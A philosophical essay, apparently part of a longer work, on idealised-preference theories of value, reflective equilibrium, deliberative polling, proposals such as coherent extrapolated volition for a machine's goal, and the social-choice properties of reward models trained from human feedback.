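Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a person's rational desires are the ones she would have after thinking about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without anyone pushing her towards a conclusion. If Marta avoids all dogs because one bit her when she was four, her fear might fade as she dwelt on how rarely dogs bite. But thinking vividly about facts can also destroy harmless desires. Allan Gibbard suggested in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that if he pictured other people's insides vividly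 enough, he might never want to eat in company again.

Knowing everything also changes what a person needs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would not want to look it up, because she would already know.

Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie is ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model. But the informed self can't sensibly want Marta to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Suppose it knows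 that a stranger's lottery ticket will win. Marta would be foolish to want to buy the ticket for 1,000 euros unless she could learn this too. Shemmer therefore concludes that what the informed self can recommend depends on what it could reliably tell her.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis counted something as a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. He did not require us to know every fact.

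In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith demanded more than Brandt and Railton did. He thought a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that being fully rational includes having desires that form a coherent and unified whole. He also expected all fully rational people to want the same things done in the same circumstances, whereas Brandt and Railton could accept that fully informed people might still want different things. Smith held that if fully rational people would not agree in this way, there would be no such reasons at all. His evidence that they would was that moral argument has often led people to agree.

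Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a similar theory by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies the idea to humanity as a whole. In the theory, we imagine a person with more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and more self-understanding and self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. The theory doesn't imply that every possible mind would agree, since a machine that wanted only to make paperclips could understand every moral argument and still keep making paperclips.

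### Reflective equilibrium

An informed person may still have conflicting values, and most of these theories give little detail about how she would resolve them. Philosophers often assume that she would use the method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). She compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles, revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version of the method, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

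Suppose Marta holds three beliefs, which come from a well-known argument by Peter Singer:

- It would be wrong to let a child drown in front of her to save an expensive coat.
- It is fine to buy the coat instead of giving the money to a charity that would save a distant child's life.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

She can make her beliefs consistent by giving up any one of them. If she gives up the second, she has to donate much more to charity. If she gives up the third, she can keep her coat and her money, but she needs to explain why distance matters. She is supposed to weigh how convincing each belief is, but the method has no rule for how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong feeling about a case. In science, we might prefer simple theories because they have often turned out to be true. If no independent truth about value exists, that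 reason doesn't apply to moral principles.

### Coherence, a unique end point and agreement

If Marta gives up one of the three beliefs, reflection has made her more coherent. But she might not give up the same one every time, and Jonas might give up a different one.

A person can become coherent in more than one way. Marta might drop the second belief if she reflected after visiting a hospital, but the third if she reflected after a family dinner. Two people could also disagree even if each could become coherent in only one way. Jonas might always end up valuing achievement most, and Ines friendship.

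People can agree without being coherent. Many people accept all three judgements in the mere addition paradox, and they might still accept them however much they learned. They would then share values that no utility function could represent.

Facts alone resolve only some conflicts. If the two duellists learned who would win, one of them would back down. But Marta could know everything about three flats and still have cyclic preferences among them. Smith's theory rules this out by making coherence part of being rational, but it doesn't determine which coherent preferences she would end up with.

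The most direct evidence on whether reflection makes individuals coherent comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments, in which people usually corrected their violations of transitivity but not those of independence. A few minutes with an explanation is much less than ideal reflection, so more people might accept independence after longer thought. But they might not, since some people sided with Allais after reading the case against him.

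### Can one mind compare every life it might lead?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no version of a person could have all the information that full-information theories require. Some experiences are hard to judge without having had them, and having one can make another impossible. His example is a first kiss. A person couldn't learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like by trying them in turn, because only one could be her first.

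We could imagine giving her amnesia after each life she tries, then restoring all her memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. Someone who suddenly remembered thousands of lives might also go mad. And because a person's outlook changes over time, she would have a different ideal self for every moment of her life, and these selves might give conflicting advice.

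Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds an objection about character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the paper by contrasting two choices. A person's tastes stay the same whether she picks liquorice or peach ice cream. But if she chooses between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of determined indifference to them, she is choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, her ideal adviser would have to take on each character completely. Rosati doubts that such an adviser would have any character of its own from which to prefer one life to the other.

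Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that the argument applies only to *full* information. We could ask instead what Marta would want if she knew as much as she can. This seems right to me, but that question might have more than one answer. If Marta could learn a great deal about one life only by losing the ability to appreciate another, she could be equally well informed in several ways, and she might want different things in each.

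Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of Marta instead of one, each developed from a different starting time and along a different path, and letting them vote and trade with one another. (The idea comes from a "parliament" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for moral theories.) No single version would need to live every life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that no version could compare every life either, but they can tolerate some error because they want a practical way for a machine to find out roughly what Marta values.

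The parliament avoids the need for amnesia, but it brings back the aggregation problem. We would have to decide which versions of Marta get seats and how to compare the strength of their preferences, which is as hard as it was for Ann and Bob. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could also produce a parliament whose members are mostly insane.

### Does the order of learning matter?

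Suppose Marta reads one book arguing that we should distrust our feelings about distant people, and another defending special loyalty to those close to us. If she starts with the first, she may see the second as a clever excuse for selfishness. If she starts with the second, she may find the first cold and never take it seriously. Her values would then depend on the order in which she read the books, even though she has the same information either way. This is plausible, since the order in which philosophers considered two moral cases affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

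The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a harder example in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Someone who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She would call the change brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. A theory on which she should read everything has to include the novel, and a theory that excludes it already favors her earlier judgment over her later one.

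A defender of idealisation can reply that a good procedure would control for order. Testers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they vary the order in which she tastes them. We could imagine Marta reading the two books in both orders, and trust only the preferences she would have either way. Controlling for order works for ice cream because the first flavour doesn't permanently change how the second one tastes. With books and lives, it might leave us with few preferences to trust. We would then get a partial ranking rather than a utility function, as with Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which uses only choices that agree in every frame.

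### Would the ideal self speak for the actual one?

These theories appeal partly because they connect a person's good with her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need not have anything to do with what moves her. An ideal self might break this connection. Marta's adviser would need empathy to understand how Marta's bluntness hurts her friends. Rosati argues that if Marta herself has little empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that a chocolate-loving version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

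Sobel replies that advice can be unfamiliar to a person without being alien to her. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to avoid asking because the answer might change what they wanted to eat. If Marta would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, the flavour already suits her. Beaulieu (1997) adds, in a thesis on Rosati's argument, that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Marta wishes she were kinder, the adviser who understands her friends' feelings appeals to something she already cares about.

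These replies are convincing when the change is small. Carlsmith imagines a much larger change, in which he has a brain the size of a galaxy, since a human brain couldn't hold anything like full information. This version of him wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain why in terms he would understand, and says only that it is a bit like happiness. It insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created this version of him, but he doesn't think this settles whether he should trust it now.

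Sobel suggested in 1994 that an ideal self could see Marta's ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. We could respond by imagining only a modestly improved Marta, who is calmer and better informed. But then we have to decide how much to improve her, and she may want different things at different stages of improvement.

### Why idealise at all?

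In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should consult people's better-informed desires at all. We have a reason to change a watch's battery if the watch may be wrong, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, it couldn't be wrong, and we would have no reason to improve the watch. On the theories above, nothing is good for Marta independently of what she wants. Enoch concludes that this leaves no good reason to consult her better-informed desires instead of her actual ones. Doing so because the results are more plausible seems to rely on an idea of what is good for her that doesn't come from her desires.

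Sobel answers that ideal conditions do help a person track what her options are really like. Taste testers clean a person's palate so that she reacts to the flavour itself and not to a trace of toothpaste. They needn't assume that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry a man she has misjudged wants him only as she falsely imagines him. A person's informed desires count for more because they are desires for the options as they are. Enoch himself allowed an exception for theories that openly revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel points out that many supporters of idealisation present their theories that way.

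I find Sobel's reply persuasive, but it justifies much less than most theories of idealised preferences include. It gives us a reason to correct Marta's picture of her options, but not to make her preferences coherent, or to make her calmer or more empathetic except where this helps her see the options accurately. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which someone's present values seem mistaken. Only one involves a simple error of fact, in which a man is devoted to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. In another, a person takes sadistic pleasure in a colleague's failures and wishes she didn't, and she may already have a perfectly accurate picture of the colleague's suffering.

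### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

We could let Marta's own preferences determine what counts as ideal. If she trusts her judgement most when she is calm and well rested, we ask what she would want then. Carlsmith raises several problems with this. Marta may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Her views about reflection would also override her other values without being tested themselves, though she might reasonably reject a method of reflection because it would lead her to abandon something she loves. Some people would choose badly even by the standards of these theories, for instance by locking in their present beliefs and refusing to learn anything new.

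Defining the ideal conditions as the ones a person would choose if she were ideal is circular, just as we can't use the best voting system to choose the best voting system without already knowing which one it is. Requiring only that her ideal self approve of the process that produced it is too easy to satisfy. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to value paperclips.

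Adding more checks doesn't help either. Suppose we define what is good for Marta as what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years. We could ask why ten copies and not a hundred, or why a thousand years and not a million. Whatever process we specify, we could specify another to check it for mistakes.

Carlsmith concludes that no single idealised self has the authority that these theories need. Marta has many possible advisers, and she has to choose which to trust and how far. He thinks such choices partly create her values, which makes his view closer to existentialism than to the idea that her true values already exist and only need to be discovered. He holds this view tentatively and admits that he hasn't explained how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

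He also offers the best reply to his own argument, which is that we can live with some vagueness, as we do with words like "bald". Almost none of Marta's plausible ideal selves would want her to spend her life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if they disagree about other things. This is a good defence of using idealisation to rule options out, but it doesn't help much with a utility function, which also has to rank the options that the ideal selves disagree about.

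In a comment on the essay, Lukas Gloor objected to the idea that Marta should trust reflection because she gains if all reasonable processes lead to the same result and loses nothing if they don't. He argued that people with firm convictions do have something to lose. If Marta is already devoted to a cause and different processes lead to different results, she might give up the cause for a result that depended on which process she happened to use.

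### What happens when people deliberate?

Nobody has observed ideal reflection, but political scientists have observed a modest version of it in deliberative polls, a format developed by James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens answer a survey about some policies. They then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with moderators, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same survey again. The event usually takes a weekend.

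In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings before and after such events. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were single-peaked along the same line. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 rank the road last, 35 the library and 25 the park. The best line has the park in the middle and fits the 75 people who don't rank the park last. If only 10 people rank the park last after discussion, the line fits 90 people, and the majority's preferences are less likely to form a cycle. But those 90 could still disagree about which project is best.

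List and colleagues found roughly this. Preferences moved closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that people had not thought much about and among those who seemed to have deliberated most effectively. Agreement about the policies themselves did not generally increase. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar and colleagues, 2010), an experiment within a poll in New Haven, likewise found a much larger effect on an obscure question about sharing tax revenue between towns than on a familiar dispute about expanding the airport.

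People sometimes agree more after discussing an issue. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Fishkin and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

The effect of discussion seems to depend heavily on its format. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of a liberal and a conservative city in Colorado discuss three political issues in groups from their own city. Most groups became more extreme, and the two cities moved further apart. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or much more uniform.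 Computer simulations by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) suggest that participants' attitudes matter too. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles in the group's preferences instead of removing them.

These results are mainly evidence about whether different people would agree, and that evidence is mixed. They can't show whether reflection makes individuals coherent, because participants had to rank three options, and any such ranking is transitive even if the preferences behind it aren't. They are also weak evidence about whether reflection has a unique end point, since each participant reflects only once. A better test would be to give similar people the same arguments in different orders and measure how much their final preferences differed.

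It would also be risky to assume that these changes would continue with more deliberation. People may move closer over a weekend because some of them learn new facts, and this could stop once they all know the facts and only their values differ. Opinions changed least on familiar issues, which fits this explanation, though people may also be more stubborn about those. And somebody had to decide which experts to invite and what counted as balanced briefing material, so a weekend of reflection depends on a prior choice about what good reflection is.

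## How do proposals for a single goal for humanity handle the conflicts?

Even if each person had a single set of idealised preferences, different people's preferences could still conflict. Some AI researchers have tried to describe a goal that a very powerful machine could pursue on behalf of all humanity. Their proposals differ in how they handle false beliefs, contradictions within a person and disagreements between people.

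### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He calls what a person would want under these conditions her "volition", as distinct from what she decides. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, Fred's volition is to have box B.

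In a harder example than correcting a belief about a box, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the rest. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. There are no such beings, but the machine predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow even after he learns this. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

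Fred's wish to be a better person settles the conflict inside him. Letting that wish decide could go wrong for Huckleberry Finn, who thinks that helping Jim makes him a bad person, unless he would drop that belief if he knew more.

Extrapolation won't always give such a clear answer. A volition is "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. It has "spread" if the machine can't predict it, and "distance" if it would be hard to explain to the person as he is now. The more muddle, spread or distance a volition has, the less weight the machine gives it.

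In Yudkowsky's proposal, when people disagree, the machine acts only on wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should shut down safely instead of guessing.

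### What happens where wishes diverge?

Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the machine leaves their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The machine should then protect people from anything that would turn them into paperclips, but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

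Leaving a question open gives us a partial ranking rather than a utility function, much like ranking only the options that a person chooses consistently. It also works best when people who disagree can each live as they prefer. If half of humanity wants to clear the last wild forest and half wants to keep it, a machine that doesn't interfere leaves the decision to whoever has the means to clear it.

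Arbital takes a similarly relaxed view of contradictions inside a person. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could give her the topping she would pick from all three, the one she would enjoy most, or whatever she would ask for after learning that her preferences form a cycle. We could also let her choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned. Any of these would help her, and none requires her to have a utility function. But they might lead to different toppings, so they wouldn't determine which utility function to give her.

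Within two days of writing down his rules for agreement, Yudkowsky worried that requiring broad agreement to change them could leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He came to see coherent extrapolated volition as a way of asking people what procedure they want, and that procedure might not involve extrapolation at all. He also admitted that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standards. He could accept this as long as the world was a good place to live, but it means the programmers' choices may affect the result.

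Another suggestion is to let people's extrapolated selves bargain in a parliament like Bostrom's. Minorities could then spend their influence on what matters most to them, so vegans might be able to protect animals. A note added to Arbital's page in 2023, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, accepts an objection to this by Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's version, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. Suppose 99% of people would use that power to create a world worth 1 to everyone, but 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Failure is then worth

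0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the majority. They would do better to accept a world worth 0 to them, so the 1% could demand all of humanity's resources in return for not creating hell.

### Does the machine have to add up utilities?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen argued that a machine serving everyone has to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Mennen applied Harsanyi's theorem with the machine in place of the group, and added the assumption that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. A machine that satisfied the axioms of expected utility but maximised anything else could make a choice that everyone thought was worse.

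Mennen uses this to argue against giving the machine a separate concern for equality. On this view, people want equality because they dislike risk, and their utilities already reflect that. Someone who values equality for its own sake would reject both this view and the Pareto condition.

The argument also works only if people have coherent preferences, which they don't. A commenter on the post assumed that extrapolation would first make those preferences coherent. On that assumption, the weighted sum depends on the least certain part of Yudkowsky's proposal.

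Another commenter objected that the assumptions conflict with bargaining. Suppose one agent cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another only about turning 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Neither would accept a machine that was certain to make the other's product, but both would accept one that tossed a coin to decide, since each would then have a 50% chance. The machine would have to rank the coin toss above both certain outcomes, which expected utility doesn't allow. The same problem arose in Diamond's kidney example, though there the reason for the toss was fairness.

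The agents could avoid the problem by tossing the coin first and then building a machine that pursues only the winner's goal. The objector replied that such a machine wouldn't represent their joint preferences, because they would have to work out the compromise themselves. Another response was that some people, such as a kidnapper whose captive the machine frees, deserve to end up worse off. But anyone who expects to lose has a reason to stop the machine from being built, so its designers may need to offer something even to people whose wishes they would rather ignore.

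### Staying close to what people want now

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rewrote Yudkowsky's example so that Fred wants to marry Susie. Fred says that she is clever and attractive, but the machine finds that she reminds him of his mother. It predicts that without this unconscious attraction, the idea would disgust him. By the same reasoning as before, Fred doesn't really want to marry Susie. Goertzel thinks most people would be very wary of a machine that told them such things and then acted on its findings.

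He also objects that a person with inconsistent desires, such as Fred, could become any one of many different people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his own mind. We could average these future Freds, but different ways of averaging may give different answers.

Goertzel therefore starts with the goals and beliefs that people have today. He proposes searching for a single set of goals and beliefs that scores well on four criteria:

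- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, so a short description is enough to specify it.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.

Goertzel's proposal is less strict about false beliefs than Yudkowsky's. A popular belief with little evidence behind it might stay in the combined set of goals and beliefs, because removing it would make the set less similar to what people think. Goertzel wants a bias towards the truth, but he doubts that even a superintelligent machine could always predict how someone who had built a life around a false belief would react to learning the truth. Each person's own goals and beliefs can contradict one another, since only the combined set has to score well on consistency.

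When people disagree, the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. Suppose three people think the top rate of tax should be 10%, 10% and 40%. A rate of 10% minimises the average distance from their views, 20% minimises the average squared distance, and 25% minimises the largest distance.

Goertzel lists many "free parameters", including the choice of average, the measures of evidence and compactness, and the weights of the four criteria. He admits that people could argue for different settings and get different results. He considers this an advantage because it gives people a family of acceptable goals to choose from. He also suspects that coherent extrapolated volition would have the same property if anyone made it precise, in which case a single weight might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

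Goertzel bases his case against extrapolation partly on experiments with a program that reasons about probabilities. He gave it inconsistent beliefs and repaired them step by step, each time replacing one belief with another that fitted the rest better. The final beliefs were sometimes very different from the original ones, even when a consistent set existed close to the originals. He gives no figures, and he accepts that repairing a program's beliefs isn't quite the same as extrapolating a person's wishes. But the finding is a good reason to look for the nearest consistent set directly, as some methods do for cyclic preferences, if the computation isn't too hard.

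The four criteria leave out how much people care about each goal. In a comment on the post, Ed Porter pointed out that we often think it fair for a minority's very strong desire to outweigh the majority's weaker, opposing one. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

### Fitting one score to many people

Companies that train language models already combine people's preferences on a large scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a "reward model", which gives every answer a score. The scores predict people's choices through a formula that economists use for people who make random mistakes. Under this formula, the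 bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to pick the higher-scoring answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it can move from the original model.

Applying the formula to a crowd assumes that everyone shares one standard and that they disagree only because of such slips.

| | False beliefs | Contradictions inside a person | Disagreement between people |
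|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | corrected | the wish to be a better person helps to settle them | action only where wishes agree |
| Aggregated volition | weighed against popularity | allowed in people, penalised in the result | the most similar set on average |
| Human feedback | kept, unless people check their facts | treated as random slips | treated as random slips |

If people really want different things, the method still produces a ranking. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, it ranks answers by the Borda rule, which here means by how often people prefer each one to another answer picked at random. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the method ranks B first, even though 60% of people prefer A to B.

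| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

B wins, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers drop C, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4 without anyone changing their mind. This is the usual failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Arrow's conditions.

This result occurs because the fitting adjusts each answer's score until the average win rate that the formula predicts for the answer matches the actual one. Raising a score always raises the predicted win rate, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores. If we fix A's score at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

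The mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, use it as an example of how developers can adopt a voting rule without intending to take a position on how to combine people's preferences.

It is less clear whether the Borda rule is a bad one. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours compromises, such as B, which nobody ranks last. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict. This looks like tidying the data, but it changes the rule. Answers then rank by how many others they beat, so the majority's choice, A, wins instead of the compromise, B.

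### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, and this can affect the scores. Suppose the sample contains four versions of A, and people are evenly split between any two of them. Each version wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while B wins only 52%. A now ranks first because the language model repeated it.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that the standard method has this weakness, and proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They picture the answers on a map, with similar ones close together, and weight each answer by the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other answer. If the four versions of A together get the same weight as B or C, the original scores return and B wins again.

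The method only works as well as the map, because somebody has to decide which answers count as similar. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that small changes in wording hardly affect how often people prefer an answer. If C were just a clumsier version of B and everyone noticed, they would all choose B over C, and this could still help B beat A.

### Scoring a worse answer higher

The Borda rule never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers, but real reward models can. They calculate scores from features that many answers share, rather than giving each answer its own score, so that they can also judge new answers. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model that adds up weighted features can score one answer above another even when everyone thinks it is worse.

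Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen with just one person. Suppose she judges answers by their accuracy plus a tenth of their humour.

| Answer | Humour | Accuracy | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precise | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

She prefers the joke to the precise answer, and the precise answer to the plain one. Suppose the reward model has to divide a limited amount of weight between humour and accuracy. Two of her three choices involve the joke, which differs from the other answers mainly in humour, so the model fits her choices best by putting nearly all the weight on humour. It then scores the plain answer above the precise one. When several people disagree, an explicit limit may be unnecessary, because large weights would fit one side's choices at the expense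 of the other's.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible formulas and with some simple neural networks. They could rule it out only for models that add up weighted features, and only with idealised data in which people compare answers that differ in every direction equally often and by equal amounts. The proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

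### Choices without strengths

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. When a population splits evenly between two answers, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or there may be two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person to make two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases, given some assumptions about people's preferences.

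If each person compares only one pair of answers, some loss of welfare is unavoidable. The more reliably people choose the answer they prefer, the less their choices reveal about how much they prefer it. When choices are very reliable, the best answer can be many times as good for people on average as the one that wins under the Borda rule. The smallest worst-case loss that any method can guarantee is then at most about half that of the Borda rule. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote, rather than scoring each answer. Brandl and Brandt proposed a similar approach for budgets. In the example with three answers, the method would always choose A, but if the majority's preferences formed a cycle, it would vary its answers.

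### Keeping more than one set of preferences

A language model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer, so it may not need a single score. Developers could fit one reward model that ranks the answers A, B, C and another that ranks them B, C, A, weighted 60% and 40%. Together these would match every comparison in the example, which no single score can do. The system could show people both A and B, let them choose a reward model, or switch between the two at random. Halpern and colleagues also discuss giving each user a personal reward model, but warn that this could reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

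Separate models don't help with decisions that affect several people at once, such as who gets a kidney. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study such decisions on the assumption that everyone judges options by the same features but may weigh them differently. They compare several ways of combining people's preferences:

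- Random dictatorship draws one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if the lot falls on them.
- Voting on each decision separately also gives people no reason to lie, because exaggerating how much they care has no effect.
- Maximising total welfare takes the strength of preferences into account, and a limit on how much any person or group can lose prevents the worst results for minorities.

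Random dictatorship has the same weakness as the parliament's fallback, because it would give the 1% who want to create hell a 1% chance of doing so. A limit on individual losses would rule that out, but someone would have to set the limit and measure everyone's welfare on a common scale.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the trouble begins with treating people's values as preferences. A preference ordering does not distinguish what someone cares about from what she does out of habit, addiction or social pressure, and it leaves out her reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks removal higher to protect people's dignity. These groups could argue about their reasons and perhaps change their minds. If we record only the two rankings, their dispute looks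 like a difference in taste. Similarly, a record of who wants Mongin's bridge would hide that people want it for contradictory reasons.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a person values, why, and how her values support one another. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also requires judging what counts as a value and what is just an urge, and people may dispute those judgements.

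Knowing people's reasons could help resolve disagreements that rest on false beliefs or misunderstandings. But the two groups might understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how much truth and dignity matter. If they share a website, somebody still has to decide which posts to remove.
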